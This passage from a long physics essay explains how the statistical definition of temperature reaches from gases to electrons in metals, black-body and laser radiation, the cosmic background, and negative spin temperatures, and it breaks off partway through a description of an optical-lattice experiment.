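| 8 | 45 | 1 | 6 | 270 |
| 9 | 55 | 0 | 1 | 55 |

Suppose all nine units start in B. Moving one to A multiplies A's ways by 3 and divides B's by about 1.6, so the total nearly doubles. Moving a third unit multiplies A's ways by 1.67 and divides B's by 1.71, so the total hardly changes. After that, each further transfer divides B's ways by a larger factor than it multiplies A's. The most probable division of the energy is therefore where moving one more unit would change both counts by about the same factor.

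In a system this small, A's share of the energy varies widely. All 24,310 arrangements are equally likely, and A holds two or three units in only 39% of them. But the relative size of the fluctuations shrinks as one over the square root of the number of particles. For 10²³ particles it is about three parts in a trillion, so in practice the most probable division is the only one anyone will observe.

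The general argument replaces the table with calculus. If body A has energy E and the total is fixed, the entropy of the pair is

S = S_A(E) + S_B(E_total − E).

This is largest where a small change in E makes no difference to it. Any energy that A gains is energy that B loses, so the condition is

∂S_A/∂E_A = ∂S_B/∂E_B.

The derivative ∂S/∂E is the entropy a body gains per joule of added energy, with its volume and number of particles held fixed. Two bodies that can exchange energy settle down when this number is the same for both, and the zeroth law requires them to have something of this kind in common. They may differ in almost everything else. MIT OpenCourseWare points out that bodies in thermal equilibrium need not have the same energy or the same entropy. Physicists define temperature by

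1/T = ∂S/∂E.

Under this definition, when a body at 300 K gains 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules (kT), its entropy rises by k and its number of microstates grows by a factor of about 2.7. This is true whether the body is a cup of tea or the Pacific Ocean. At 600 K, the same growth takes twice as much energy. The hotter a body is, the smaller the proportional increase in microstates from a given amount of energy.

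### Agreement with the older meanings

Before anyone counted microstates, "hotter" already meant that heat would flow out of a body and into a colder one. Oregon State University's *Temperature and Entropy Handout* treats predicting this direction as the whole purpose of a temperature scale. To check that the new definition gets it right, let a small amount of energy δE pass into A from B. The total entropy changes by

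δS = (1/T_A − 1/T_B) δE.

Entropy rises only if 1/T_A is greater than 1/T_B, so energy flows from the body with the lower 1/T to the body with the higher. For positive temperatures, this means from higher T to lower T. When one joule passes from a large body at 400 K to a large body at 200 K, the first loses 0.0025 joules per kelvin of entropy and the second gains 0.005. Dividing the net gain of 0.0025 by k gives 1.8 × 10²⁰, so the number of microstates grows by a factor of e to that power. The joule could go back by chance only if the bodies entered a correspondingly tiny fraction of the available states. The statistical theory allows this, as Feyerabend said, but it is so improbable that nobody will ever see it happen.

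In Chang's terms, this is conformity, since the new definition keeps the old ordering. But the ordering alone doesn't justify the formula, because heat would still flow from higher T to lower if we set ∂S/∂E equal to 1/T² instead. To choose between the two formulas, we need overlap, meaning cases where temperature already has a numerical value.

Kelvin's reversible engine is one such case. The hot body loses entropy Q₁/T₁ and the cold body gains Q₂/T₂, while the engine returns to its starting state. The total entropy can't fall, and it can't rise either, because running the engine backwards would then make it fall. So Q₁/T₁ equals Q₂/T₂, which is Kelvin's definition. For the oven and the melting ice described earlier, 1,000 joules divided by 455 K and 600 joules divided by 273 K both come to 2.2 joules per kelvin. Using 1/T² instead of 1/T would have made the heats proportional to the squares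 of the temperatures.

The ideal gas is the other case. Norsen shows how to count its microstates with some geometry. N molecules have 3N velocity components between them. If the total energy is E and each molecule has mass m, the squares of these components must add up to 2E/m. The allowed velocities therefore lie on a sphere of radius √(2E/m), in a space of 3N dimensions. The surface of such a sphere grows as the radius to the power 3N − 1, and when N is around 10²³ the −1 makes no difference. So W is proportional to E^(3N/2). Each molecule can also be anywhere in the volume V, which contributes a factor of V^N. The entropy is then

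S = (3/2)Nk ln E + Nk ln V + constant.

Its derivative with respect to energy is (3/2)Nk/E. Setting this equal to 1/T gives E = (3/2)NkT, the familiar result of (3/2)kT per molecule.

Counting states also yields the ideal gas law, which kinetic theory had to assume in order to introduce temperature. If a movable wall separates two bodies, the argument about shared energy applies equally to shared volume, and it identifies pressure with T × ∂S/∂V. For the gas, this is NkT/V.

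If the definition of T is right for an ideal gas, it is right for every other system too. The University of Cambridge's *Classical Gases* explains that any system can in principle come to equilibrium with an ideal gas, and that both then have the same ∂S/∂E.

People can measure the entropy of a lump of iron indirectly, even though nobody can count its microstates. They add known amounts of energy and record how much the temperature rises, which gives the heat capacity C. Adding up C/T over small steps of temperature gives the change in entropy. Experimenters can therefore test a count of microstates most easily by measuring heat capacities, which also provided some of the clearest evidence that temperature isn't mean kinetic energy.

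### Electrons in copper

In classical physics, the kinetic definition also holds for the atoms of liquids and solids, because particles in equilibrium have an average translational kinetic energy of (3/2)kT even when they exert strong forces on each other. This is partly why the definition seemed to capture what temperature is. It breaks down where quantum effects are strong, as in an ordinary copper wire.

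Each copper atom contributes roughly one electron that can move freely through the metal. The Pauli exclusion principle forbids two electrons from occupying the same quantum state, so even at absolute zero they fill the available states from the lowest energy up. The energy of the highest filled state is the Fermi energy, which in copper is about 7 electronvolts (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). The University of Cambridge's *Quantum Gases* shows that the mean kinetic energy of such electrons is three fifths of the Fermi energy, which is 4.2 electronvolts for copper.

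A classical gas would need to be at about 32,000 K to have that much kinetic energy per particle. Yet the wire and its electrons are at room temperature. The electrons constantly exchange energy with the copper atoms, and if mean kinetic energy determined the direction of heat flow, they would heat the atoms until the wire melted.

Counting only some of the motion can save the kinetic definition in some cases. *Beyond Popular Science* (Silver, 2026) mentions a supersonic jet of gas that is cold although its molecules have a great deal of kinetic energy. Here one can subtract the motion that the molecules have in common. But the electrons in a wire that carries no current have no common motion to subtract, since as many travel one way as the other.

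Another option is to count only the energy above what the electrons would have at absolute zero. In copper at 300 K, this excess is about 0.00024 electronvolts per electron, which a classical gas would have at just under 2 K. Calculating the wire's temperature from the total kinetic energy therefore gives 32,000 K, and calculating it from the excess gives 2 K, although the wire is at 300 K.

The excess is so small because electrons deep in the pile can't absorb small amounts of energy. At room temperature, kT is about 0.026 electronvolts, and the states that far above them are already full. Only the electrons near the top have empty states close enough above them. Warming the wire from absolute zero to 300 K therefore raises the electrons' mean energy by less than a hundredth of one per cent. It also adds little entropy, because so few electrons can change their state. Temperature depends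 on the ratio of added energy to added entropy, which is the same for the electrons as for the vibrating atoms around them.

Heat capacities confirm this. If the conduction electrons behaved like a classical gas, each would add (3/2)k to copper's heat capacity, about half of what each atom contributes by vibrating. In the quantum calculation, the electrons contribute only about an eightieth of the classical figure at room temperature, which is negligible beside the vibrations. The two contributions become comparable only when the metal is cooled to around 1 K, because the vibrations' contribution falls much faster with temperature. Measurements at these temperatures, in copper and many other metals, are within about 20% of the value calculated by ignoring the electric repulsion between electrons, which is surprisingly close given how strong the repulsion is.

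### A vibrating atom

Vibrating atoms also depart from the kinetic rule, though less extremely than electrons. In classical physics, each independent way of moving has an average energy of ½kT, a result known as equipartition. An oscillator also stores an average of ½kT in the stretching of its "spring", for a total of kT.

The quantum result follows from the kind of counting used in the table. Take N oscillators that hold q units of energy between them, each unit of size ε. One more unit multiplies the number of microstates by (q + N)/(q + 1), which for large numbers is close to 1 + N/q. But by the definition of temperature, adding energy ε multiplies the number of microstates by e^(ε/kT). Setting the two equal gives the average energy per oscillator above its minimum:

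qε/N = ε / (e^(ε/kT) − 1).

The oscillator has a minimum energy of ½ε. When ε is much smaller than kT, its average energy above that minimum is very nearly kT, as in the classical theory. When ε is much larger than kT, the average is close to zero, because a typical exchange of energy is too small to supply even one unit of ε.

How much this matters depends on the stiffness of the material. For the fastest vibrations, ε equals kT at about 100 K in lead, which is soft, and at about 2,000 K in diamond. At 300 K, the lead oscillator behaves almost classically, with an average kinetic energy of 2.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The diamond oscillator has absorbed less than 1% of the heat that equipartition predicts, but its large minimum energy gives it an average kinetic energy of 6.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the lead and diamond touch at this temperature, no heat flows between them, even though the diamond oscillator's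 average kinetic energy is more than three times the lead oscillator's.

Physicists had seen a sign of this before quantum theory. For a gas of two-atom molecules that can move, rotate and vibrate, classical theory predicts a heat capacity of (7/2)k per molecule. Measured values agree only at very high temperatures. As the gas cools, first the vibrations and then the rotations stop taking up energy.

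These cases show why the statistical definition replaced the kinetic one. It explains why the kinetic rule works when kT is large compared with the gaps between energy levels and the particles aren't crowded into the lowest states, and it gives the right answer where the rule fails. Identifying temperature with mean kinetic energy works for air, so no study of air could have shown that it fails for electrons.

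### What the bodies must have in common

The argument about shared energy never mentions what either body consists of. It does make other demands.

The bodies must be able to exchange energy, yet interact so weakly that their total energy is the sum of their separate energies. According to the University of Cambridge notes, these requirements contradict each other if taken literally, since any interaction strong enough to move energy also shifts the energy levels a little. For two blocks of metal the shift is negligible, because the forces between atoms are short-range and affect only the layers in contact. But gravity acts between all the parts of a large object, so the energy of a star isn't the sum of the energies its two halves would have on their own.

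The total entropy must also be at a maximum, not a minimum, where the derivatives are equal. It is always at a maximum if both bodies get hotter when they gain energy, as nearly everything does. A black hole gets colder when it gains energy, so it can be at the same temperature as its surroundings without being in stable equilibrium with them.

A system must have many parts to have a temperature, because otherwise the most probable division of energy isn't overwhelmingly probable. It makes no sense to ask for the temperature of a single electron. There is no sharp lower limit, though, and Silver notes that physicists routinely speak of the temperature of a few dozen atoms. With few parts, the exact definition of entropy also starts to matter. One definition counts the states at a given energy, and another, the Gibbs volume entropy, counts all the states up to that energy. According to MIT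 OpenCourseWare, when the number of parts N is large, the two differ by an amount of order ln N, while the entropy is proportional to N.

The bodies need time to settle, and how much time they get affects which microstates count. The carbon atoms in a diamond could rearrange themselves into graphite, but at room temperature they won't do so in any period that concerns us, so physicists leave those arrangements out when they calculate the diamond's entropy. Steane gives the more extreme example of an isolated oscillator with a definite energy, which stays in one state forever. People would not normally call that thermal equilibrium.

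Finally, there must be an agreed way to count states. Boltzmann's method relied on a grid whose justification was doubtful, but temperature is less sensitive to the grid than entropy is. If a finer grid multiplies W by a fixed number, the entropy rises by a constant, which does not affect the derivative ∂S/∂E. The same applies to a dispute about whether swapping two identical molecules produces a new microstate. Counting the swaps multiplies W by N!, the number of ways to order N molecules, which changes the entropy of the gas but not its temperature. Physicists could therefore agree about temperatures while disagreeing about what the microstates were.

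Any two things that meet these conditions have comparable temperatures. They both hold energy, a joule in one is equivalent to a joule in the other, and each has a number of microstates that depends on its energy. Steane remarks that a heat reservoir, a body so large that its temperature stays fixed whatever it is touching, can be any kind of system at all. Suppose a small system touches a reservoir at temperature T. Each time the small system takes energy E, the reservoir loses that energy, and its number of microstates falls by a factor of e^(E/kT). So the probability of finding the small system in a particular state of energy E is proportional to

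e^(−E/kT).

This is the Boltzmann distribution. The only property of the reservoir that appears in the formula is its temperature, so nobody could tell from the small system's behaviour whether it was in contact with water or iron.

Silver concludes that a system on its own has energy but has a temperature only in relation to possible exchanges with other systems. This is partly right, because an isolated body's temperature predicts what would happen if it touched something else. But ∂S/∂E depends only on the body's own states, and one can calculate it without specifying the other object. Temperature is therefore a property of the body itself, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

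To compare the welfare of a person and an octopus in this way, we would need a counterpart to energy that is present in both and measurable in the same units. It isn't clear what that would be. Showing that both creatures have states that are better or worse for them would let us rank each creature's states, but that alone would not put the two rankings on one scale.

### The kelvin since 2019

Until May 2019, the triple point of water defined the kelvin, and laboratories had to measure Boltzmann's constant. Boltzmann's constant now defines the kelvin, with a fixed value of exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and laboratories have to measure the triple point instead. It is still 273.16 K, to within about a ten-thousandth of a kelvin.

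A change of one kelvin is now defined as a change of 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules in kT. The definition does not depend on any particular substance, so a laboratory can use any apparatus whose behaviour depends on kT in a known way. For example, the speed of sound in a dilute gas depends on kT and the mass of the atoms, and the electrical noise in a resistor depends on kT and the resistance. Before they fixed the value of k, physicists measured it by several such methods and checked that the results agreed. Wedgwood's contemporaries had no theory that unified their methods of measuring temperature in this way.

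*Classical Gases* describes Boltzmann's constant as a conversion factor that appears in the equations only because people measured temperature and energy in different units before they knew how closely the two were connected. One could drop the kelvin and give room temperature as about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This is the energy needed to multiply the number of microstates of a body at room temperature by about 2.7, not the energy the body contains, and it is the same for a spoon as for the table it lies on.

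## The temperature of radiation

An oven with its air pumped out and its walls kept at 500 K contains almost no molecules, but the walls fill it with radiation, most of it infrared. Physicists say this radiation is also at 500 K. The kinetic definition can't explain what they mean. The explanation began with an experiment in which mirrors seemed to reflect cold.

### Exchanges between equally hot bodies

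Around 1790, Marc-Auguste Pictet of Geneva set two concave mirrors facing each other, ten and a half feet apart, with a thermometer at the focus of one. When he put a cold object at the focus of the other, the thermometer fell.

Pierre Prevost explained this in 1791 without supposing that there are rays of cold, in a paper collected in *The Laws of Radiation and Absorption* (Prevost, Stewart and colleagues, 1901). He held that every body gives off heat rays all the time, whatever is around it. If the thermometer and the object are equally hot, each sends the other ten particles of heat for every ten it receives. If the object loses a tenth of its heat, it returns only nine for every ten it receives, and the thermometer cools.

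Prevost applied the same reasoning to two adjoining cubes of empty space. Heat crosses freely between them, and they are in equilibrium when equal amounts cross in each direction. He wrongly thought heat was a fluid made of particles, but he showed that the argument works equally well for waves. The argument gives thermal equilibrium a meaning for regions that contain no matter.

Around 1860, Gustav Kirchhoff worked out what the radiation in such a region depends on. A body inside a closed, opaque container at the same temperature can't warm up or cool down, because heat would then pass unaided between equally hot bodies, which the second law forbids. The body must therefore emit exactly as much radiation as it absorbs, so a poor absorber must also be a poor emitter.

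Balfour Stewart had reached much the same law by experiment. In one test he coated a block of wood with powdered table salt, blackened one side with soot and heated the block to 212 °F. The white side gave off 83.1% as much radiation as the black side. By Stewart's law, the salt also absorbs 83.1% of the radiation that reaches it and reflects the other 16.9%. In a hot enclosure, the rays the salt emits and reflects are together as strong as the rays from soot.

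The same holds for each colour separately. Suppose a small hole joins two equally hot cavities, one lined with soot and the other with dull metal, and a filter in the hole lets through only a narrow band of colour. If the sooty cavity contained more radiation of that colour, more would leave it than came back, and the metal cavity would get hotter while the sooty one cooled. That would again be heat passing unaided between equally hot bodies. Kirchhoff's own proof is more elaborate, with a thin plate in place of the filter, but it reaches the same conclusion. The radiation inside a closed cavity depends only on the temperature, not on the size, shape or material of the walls.

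Kirchhoff also tested some odd consequences. A tourmaline crystal absorbs more light of one polarization (direction of vibration) than of the other, so a glowing tourmaline should emit more of the first, and it did. He also melted sodium phosphate in a platinum ring. The clear drop it formed absorbed almost no visible light, and it stayed dark while the platinum around it shone brightly.

The walls must absorb some radiation. Planck (1914), in *The Theory of Heat Radiation*, points out that a cavity with perfectly reflecting walls could keep any mixture of colours indefinitely. But adding a tiny speck of carbon, which absorbs and emits every colour, gradually converts the radiation into the mixture that Kirchhoff's argument requires. Physicists call this mixture black radiation, because a perfectly black body emits it. Planck assigns it the temperature of any body that would be in equilibrium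 with it. He partly agrees with the encyclopedia of 1892, since he says that an absolute vacuum has no definite temperature, but he holds that the radiation in the space does have one.

### Energy, entropy and the fourth power

Radiation pushes on the walls of a cavity, as a gas does. Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism implies that the pressure of black radiation is a third of its energy density u, the energy per unit volume. With this, one can work out how the energy depends on temperature.

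Let the cavity have volume V and a movable wall. The heat that enters it goes into the energy of the radiation and the work of pushing the wall, so the change in entropy is

dS = (dU + p dV)/T, with U = uV and p = u/3.

If the volume grows while the temperature stays fixed, each new unit of volume needs energy u and work u/3. The entropy per unit volume is therefore s = 4u/3T. If the temperature rises while the volume stays fixed, no work is done and ds = du/T. These two statements agree only if du/u = 4dT/T, which gives

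u = aT⁴ and s = (4/3)aT³

where a is a constant. Doubling the temperature multiplies the energy by 16. At 300 K, a cubic metre contains only about six millionths of a joule of radiation, which is why nobody notices its contribution to the heat of a room.

Josef Stefan proposed the fourth-power law in 1879 from rough measurements, and Boltzmann derived it in 1884. Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim checked it against a gas thermometer between 100 and 1,300 °C. Planck suggests using the law to define temperature where gas thermometers disagree or can't work. In Chang's terms, before anyone relied on radiation in a new range, it had passed the overlap test, a test that Wedgwood's clay never passed.

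The statistical definition requires temperature to be the rate at which energy changes with entropy. For a small change in T, u changes by 4aT³ dT and s by 4aT² dT, so

du/ds = T.

The temperature of radiation is the same quantity that determines whether matter gains or loses energy, so a wall at 310 K loses energy to radiation at 300 K just as it would to a solid at 300 K.

But this shows only that the theory is consistent, because the derivation began by dividing the heat by the wall's temperature. Counting microstates gives an independent check.

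### Planck's spectrum

Radiation in a cavity consists of waves with many different frequencies and directions. Each possible pattern of vibration is a mode, and in quantum theory a mode of frequency ν can gain or lose energy only in units of hν, where h is Planck's constant. These units are photons. A mode is therefore an oscillator like the vibrating atoms in a crystal, and the same counting gives its average energy, hν/(e^(hν/kT) − 1). A unit of volume has 8πν²/c³ modes per unit of frequency, where c is the speed of light. Multiplying the two gives Planck's law for the energy at each frequency:

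u_ν = (8πhν³/c³) / (e^(hν/kT) − 1).

Adding this up over all frequencies gives aT⁴ again, and now a can be calculated from h, k and c. The spectrum has a single peak, which moves to shorter wavelengths as the temperature rises. At 300 K the peak is at about 10 micrometres, in the infrared, and at 5,800 K it is at about 0.5 micrometres, in visible light.

The k in Planck's law is the same constant as in the gas law, so Planck could use measurements of radiation from hot cavities to calculate how many atoms there are in a given mass of gas, and from that the charge of a single electron. He got 4.69 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units. J. J. Thomson's experiments on gas ions gave 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which most physicists trusted more. Later experiments gave results closer to Planck's value, which is about 2% below the modern one. That agreement would be very hard to explain if "temperature" had meant one thing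 for gases and another for radiation.

### The cosmic background

The most famous black radiation comes from the sky. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported a faint microwave signal from every part of the sky, as strong as black radiation at about 3.5 K would be. They had measured it at only one wavelength, so they couldn't tell whether it had Planck's spectrum. The COBE satellite, launched in 1989, compared the sky's radiation at many wavelengths with that of a black body on board. The sky's radiation matched Planck's law for 2.725 K, with deviations smaller than one ten-thousandth of the peak intensity.

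Interstellar gas provides a second measurement. Molecules of cyanogen, each a carbon atom joined to a nitrogen atom, can rotate only at certain rates, and the proportion at each rate depends on the temperature of whatever they exchange energy with. In 1941, long before anyone had detected the radiation, Andrew McKellar calculated a temperature of about 2.3 K from the starlight that these molecules absorb. Modern measurements of this kind agree with the satellite's to within a few hundredths of a kelvin.

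The cosmic background radiation last exchanged much energy with matter when the universe was a hot gas at about 3,000 K. Distances have since grown about 1,100-fold. Planck proved that black radiation in a reflecting cavity stays black if the cavity expands slowly, even without a speck of carbon to absorb and re-emit it. He also proved that T³V stays constant, where T is the temperature and V the volume, so the temperature halves when the cavity's width doubles. The universe has no walls, but its expansion stretches the waves in the same way, so the radiation has cooled to 3,000 K divided by 1,100, or about 2.7 K.

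Temperature was successfully extended to radiation for two reasons. First, radiation exchanges energy with matter, so "in equilibrium with a body at 500 K" had a meaning before anyone had a theory of photons. Second, as long as the radiation is black, a thermometer in the wall, the total energy, the shape of the spectrum and the brightness of any one colour all give the same temperature.

### Radiation that is not in equilibrium

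Most light isn't black radiation. Planck gives a simple example. Take a reflecting cavity full of black radiation at 300 K and open a hole into an empty reflecting chamber of the same size. The radiation spreads through both. Each ray keeps its colour, but there is now half as much energy in each unit of volume. According to Planck, this radiation has a definite entropy but "no definite temperature". There are several ways to assign it one:

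- Its *colour temperature* is that of black radiation whose spectrum has the same shape. This is still 300 K.
- Its *effective temperature* is that of black radiation with the same total energy. Half the energy density gives 252 K.
- Its *brightness temperature* is that of black radiation with the same intensity at one frequency and in one direction. This is about 240 K in the middle of the spectrum and falls towards 150 K at the longest wavelengths.

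If someone drops in a speck of carbon, all three become 252 K.

Sunlight shows a much larger split. Its spectrum has roughly the shape of black radiation at 5,800 K. Its brightness temperature is also about 5,800 K in visible light, but only for someone looking straight at the Sun, which fills about 1/185,000 of the sky. In most other directions, above the atmosphere, the background is at 2.7 K. Sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square metre at the Earth's distance, and black radiation with the same energy density would be at 278 K. (Astronomers also speak of the Sun's own effective temperature, which they calculate from the energy leaving each square metre of its surface. That is about 5,770 K.)

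The colour of light can be badly misleading about the temperature of the matter it comes from. *Non LTE radiation processes*, which deals with gases out of local equilibrium, notes that visible light from the Sun's corona has the colour temperature of the Sun's surface, because the corona scatters light from there. The corona's electrons are at more than a million kelvin.

*How Hot Is Radiation?* (Essex, Kennedy and Berry, 2003) examines a more extreme case, a one-milliwatt red helium-neon laser. The room around it is at 300 K and the gas inside is at about 400 K, but neither is the temperature of the light. Setting the energy of one photon equal to kT gives about 20,000 K, but that is the temperature of some other radiation with a different spectrum. Treating laser light as infinitely hot, as physicists often do, would make a pocket pointer as hot as a powerful X-ray laser.

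Essex and his co-authors calculate the brightness temperature by counting the ways to distribute photons among modes. If a mode contains n photons on average, the result is

T = hν / (k ln(1 + 1/n)).

The laser has around four million photons per mode, compared with about 0.02 for sunlight of the same red colour, because it concentrates its energy in a very narrow range of frequencies and directions. The paper's figures give a temperature of about 90 billion kelvin at the centre of the beam.

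| | Sunlight above the atmosphere | Red laser beam |
|---|---|---|
| Power per square metre | 1,361 W | about 1,270 W |
| Colour temperature | about 5,800 K | none, since the spectrum is a single narrow line |
| Effective temperature, from energy density | 278 K | 274 K |
| Brightness temperature along the beam | about 5,800 K | about 90 billion K |

The laser doesn't burn a hand, because its power is only a milliwatt and because skin loses heat in every direction and at many frequencies, while the beam supplies it in only one direction and at one frequency. The beam's temperature of 90 billion kelvin still has a physical meaning, because matter that could exchange energy only with the beam would keep gaining energy until it reached that temperature.

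For this reason, Essex and colleagues regard brightness temperature as a real temperature. It is the derivative of energy with respect to entropy for one small part of the radiation, and it determines which way energy flows between that part and matter. They require each part's entropy to depend only on its own energy, and the phases of the waves to be random. *Spontaneous Emission, Work Potential and Relaxation-Limited Processes* (2026) also starts from this derivative, dE/dS, but calls the result only an "effective" temperature unless the radiation is black, which gives "effective" yet another sense.

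They disagree mainly about the word "temperature". On either view, the radiation as a whole no longer has a single temperature, because the entropy it gains from an extra joule depends on the frequency and direction at which the joule is added. Separate temperatures for each frequency and direction are still useful for tracking entropy. *On the temperature distribution of a body heated by radiation* (2022) defines temperatures this way and proves that a body in a steady state emits at least as much entropy as it absorbs. For example, a small black ball in sunlight settles at 278 K, where it emits as much energy as it absorbs but about 20 times as much entropy.

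Which temperature to use depends on the purpose. The right figure is 278 K for estimating how warm that ball will get, and 5,800 K for a solar furnace. Planck mentions that a lens made of ice can ignite something at its focus while the lens itself stays at 0 °C. But no lens or mirror can use sunlight to heat a target above the temperature of the Sun's surface, because heat would then flow unaided from a colder body to a hotter one.

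## Spin systems and negative temperatures

The nuclei in a magnetized crystal can have their own temperature, which can be negative on the kelvin scale, though this doesn't make them colder than absolute zero. The statistical definition of temperature, 1/T = ∂S/∂E, gives a negative value whenever adding energy to a system reduces its number of microstates.

A gas never behaves like this, because its molecules can always move faster, and more energy always gives them more ways to share it. Nuclear spins, the tiny magnets mentioned earlier, have a maximum energy. In the simplest case, a spin in a magnetic field has only two states, a lower-energy one in which it points along the field and a higher-energy one in which it points against it. Once it points against the field, it can't take in any more energy.

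Suppose there are N such spins, each needs an energy ε to go from the lower state to the upper one, and n of them are in the upper state (excited). The total energy is nε. The number of microstates is the number of ways to choose which n spins are excited:

W = N! / (n! (N − n)!)

Frenkel and Warren (2014), in *Gibbs, Boltzmann, and negative temperatures*, derive the temperature from this. When N is large, the entropy k ln W is very nearly

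S = k [N ln N − n ln n − (N − n) ln(N − n)].

Exciting one more spin adds energy ε and changes the entropy by k ln((N − n)/n), so

1/T = (k/ε) ln((N − n)/n).

For 100 spins this gives:

| Spins excited | Microstates | T, in units of ε/k | 1/T, in units of k/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 0.46 | 2.20 |
| 25 | 2.4 × 10²³ | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| 40 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 2.47 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | infinite | 0 |
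| 60 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | −2.47 | −0.41 |
| 75 | 2.4 × 10²³ | −0.91 | −1.10 |
| 90 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | −0.46 | −2.20 |

Like any other system, this one gains microstates as it gains energy until 50 of its 100 spins are excited, but beyond that point more energy means fewer microstates. When all 100 spins are excited, only one arrangement is possible, as when none are. Physicists call a state with more than half the spins excited an inverted population.

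### Hotter than any positive temperature

When a set of 100 spins with 75 excited touches a second set of 100 with 25 excited, in the same field, energy can pass between them. Moving one unit from the first set to the second leaves 74 excited spins in the first and 26 in the second. Each change multiplies that set's microstates by 75/26, or about 2.9, so the pair has about 8.3 times as many as before. Energy therefore flows from the set at temperature −0.91 to the set at +0.91 until both have about 50 excited spins.

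Spins at a negative temperature will lose energy to a body at any positive temperature, because energy flows from the body with the lower 1/T to the body with the higher, and a negative 1/T is lower than any positive one. Spins at −300 K would heat even a gas at a billion kelvin. Every negative temperature is therefore hotter than every positive one, in the oldest sense of "hotter", where the hotter body is the one that heat flows out of.

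From coldest to hottest, temperatures run from just above zero up to plus infinity, then from minus infinity up to just below zero. Plus and minus infinity are the same state, with half the spins excited. The jump between them comes from the numbering, since nothing sudden happens to the spins. As the number of excited spins rises from 49 to 51, T goes from +25 to infinity and then to −25, while 1/T only moves from +0.04 to −0.04.

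So 1/T is the smoother variable, although it runs backwards, with high values for cold bodies. The scale −1/T, which Skow used to question whether Kelvin's numbers are special, reverses that order. It rises steadily with energy, from −1.10 with 25 spins excited through 0 to +1.10 with 75. Baldovin, Iubini and colleagues (2021) review the subject in *Statistical Mechanics of Systems with Negative Temperature* and regard the use of T instead of 1/T as a historical inheritance with no fundamental reason for it. The choice hardly matters for positive temperatures, because both scales put bodies in an order that is easy to follow, but once negative temperatures are included, Kelvin's numbers put the hottest states below the coldest.

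### Reversing a magnetic field

Edward Purcell and Robert Pound produced a negative temperature in 1951, in a crystal of lithium fluoride. Their method depended on the nuclear spins exchanging energy with each other much faster than with the lattice, the framework of vibrating atoms around them. The spins exchange energy with each other in about a hundred-thousandth of a second, according to Baldovin and colleagues, but take minutes to exchange it with the lattice, even at room temperature.

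For those minutes the spins are in equilibrium with each other but not with the lattice, so the crystal has two temperatures, the *spin temperature* and the lattice temperature. An ordinary thermometer taped to the crystal would measure only the lattice temperature. Other cases of two temperatures occur in matter far from equilibrium.

Purcell and Pound let the crystal settle in a strong magnetic field, where slightly more of its nuclei pointed along the field than against it. Then they reversed the field too fast for the spins to respond, so the majority now pointed against the field and had the higher energy. On the simplest account, this changes a spin temperature of 300 K to −300 K. If they had reversed the field slowly, the spins would have turned with it and stayed at a positive temperature.

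The inversion was slight. In a field of one tesla, each energy level of a lithium nucleus holds about three in a million fewer nuclei than the level below at 300 K, and about three in a million more at −300 K. But a crystal contains so many nuclei that the inversion produced a measurable magnetization, pointing against the field.

Over several minutes, the spins lost their extra energy to the lattice and the magnetization returned to normal. Their temperature went from −300 K to minus infinity, which is the same temperature as plus infinity, and then down to 300 K, without passing through zero. While their temperature was negative, the spins gained entropy as they lost energy, which is what a negative temperature means.

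Silver gives more striking evidence that inverted states are physically distinctive. Neighbouring silver nuclei have less energy when they point in opposite directions, so at a low positive temperature they tend to alternate. At a negative temperature, high-energy arrangements are more likely, so neighbours should line up. Experimenters who measured the response of very cold silver to a magnetic field found evidence of regions of aligned nuclei, which would be unstable at any positive temperature.

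### Ramsey's conditions

In 1956 Norman Ramsey worked out the thermodynamics of such states systematically. He set three conditions for a negative temperature:

1. The system's parts must be in equilibrium with each other, so that it has a temperature at all.
2. There must be an upper limit to the energy of its possible states.
3. It must be thermally isolated from everything that fails either of the first two conditions.

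The first condition rules out most lasers. A simple laser amplifies light because more of its atoms are in an upper energy level than in a lower one. Putting the numbers of atoms in the two levels into the formula for 1/T would give a negative temperature. But a steady supply of energy from outside maintains this population inversion, and Baldovin and colleagues point out that such an inversion need not be an equilibrium of any sort.

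The second condition explains why negative temperatures are so rare. Baldovin and colleagues prove that if particles have the usual kinetic energy, ½mv² each, and their potential energy depends only on their positions, then the number of states at a given energy never falls as the energy rises. Nearly all ordinary matter meets these assumptions, including the vibrating atoms in lithium fluoride. The third condition matters because the spins can stay at a negative temperature only until those atoms absorb the spins' energy.

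Ramsey also had to change one statement of the second law of thermodynamics. The usual wording forbids turning heat from a single body into work with no other effect, because the body would lose entropy and nothing else would gain any. But a body at a negative temperature gains entropy when it gives up heat, so an engine can turn all of that heat into work. For such a body, the law instead forbids an engine from turning work entirely into heat and putting it into the body with no other effect. Ramsey's wording covers both positive and negative temperatures.

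This allows an engine to have an efficiency above 1. Suppose an engine takes 300 joules from a body at −300 K, whose entropy rises by 1 joule per kelvin. It can then take another 300 joules from a body at +300 K, whose entropy falls by the same amount, and deliver all 600 joules as work. Carnot's definition of efficiency divides the work by the heat taken from the hotter body, so this engine has an efficiency of 2.

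The engine's efficiency is exactly 1 if one counts the heat from both bodies, as Baldovin and colleagues do, but preparing the body at −300 K takes more work than the engine gives back. The engine also can't pass gradually from a positive temperature to a negative one without exchanging heat, because its entropy would have to pass through a maximum at infinite temperature. It needs a sudden step, such as Purcell and Pound's reversal of the magnetic field.

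Physicists are still proposing ways to restate the second law. *An Extended Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2025) gives versions of the first and second laws that cover both positive and negative temperatures. Bauer (2026), in *Work extraction from a single negative-temperature bath*, tries to keep the idea that heat flows from hot to cold. He treats the machines that extract the work as a system whose temperature he calculates from their information entropy. In his examples, the machines are cooler than the body they draw on, so extracting work from it counts as an ordinary flow of heat.

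### Atoms, vortices and light

For decades, the best examples of negative temperature involved spins, whose energy depends on their direction, not their motion. In 2013 Braun and colleagues reported a negative temperature for moving atoms. They cooled potassium atoms until most shared a single quantum state, and held them in an optical lattice, a grid of shallow wells made by crossing laser beams. Atoms can tunnel between wells, but the lattice restricts their motion so that their kinetic energy has a maximum within the states available to them.

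The procedure had four steps:

1. The atoms repelled each other and settled into ordinary equilibrium in a bowl-shaped trap.
2. The experimenters deepened the wells so that atoms could no longer move between them.
3. They switched the force between atoms from repulsion to attraction, and the trap from a bowl to a hill.
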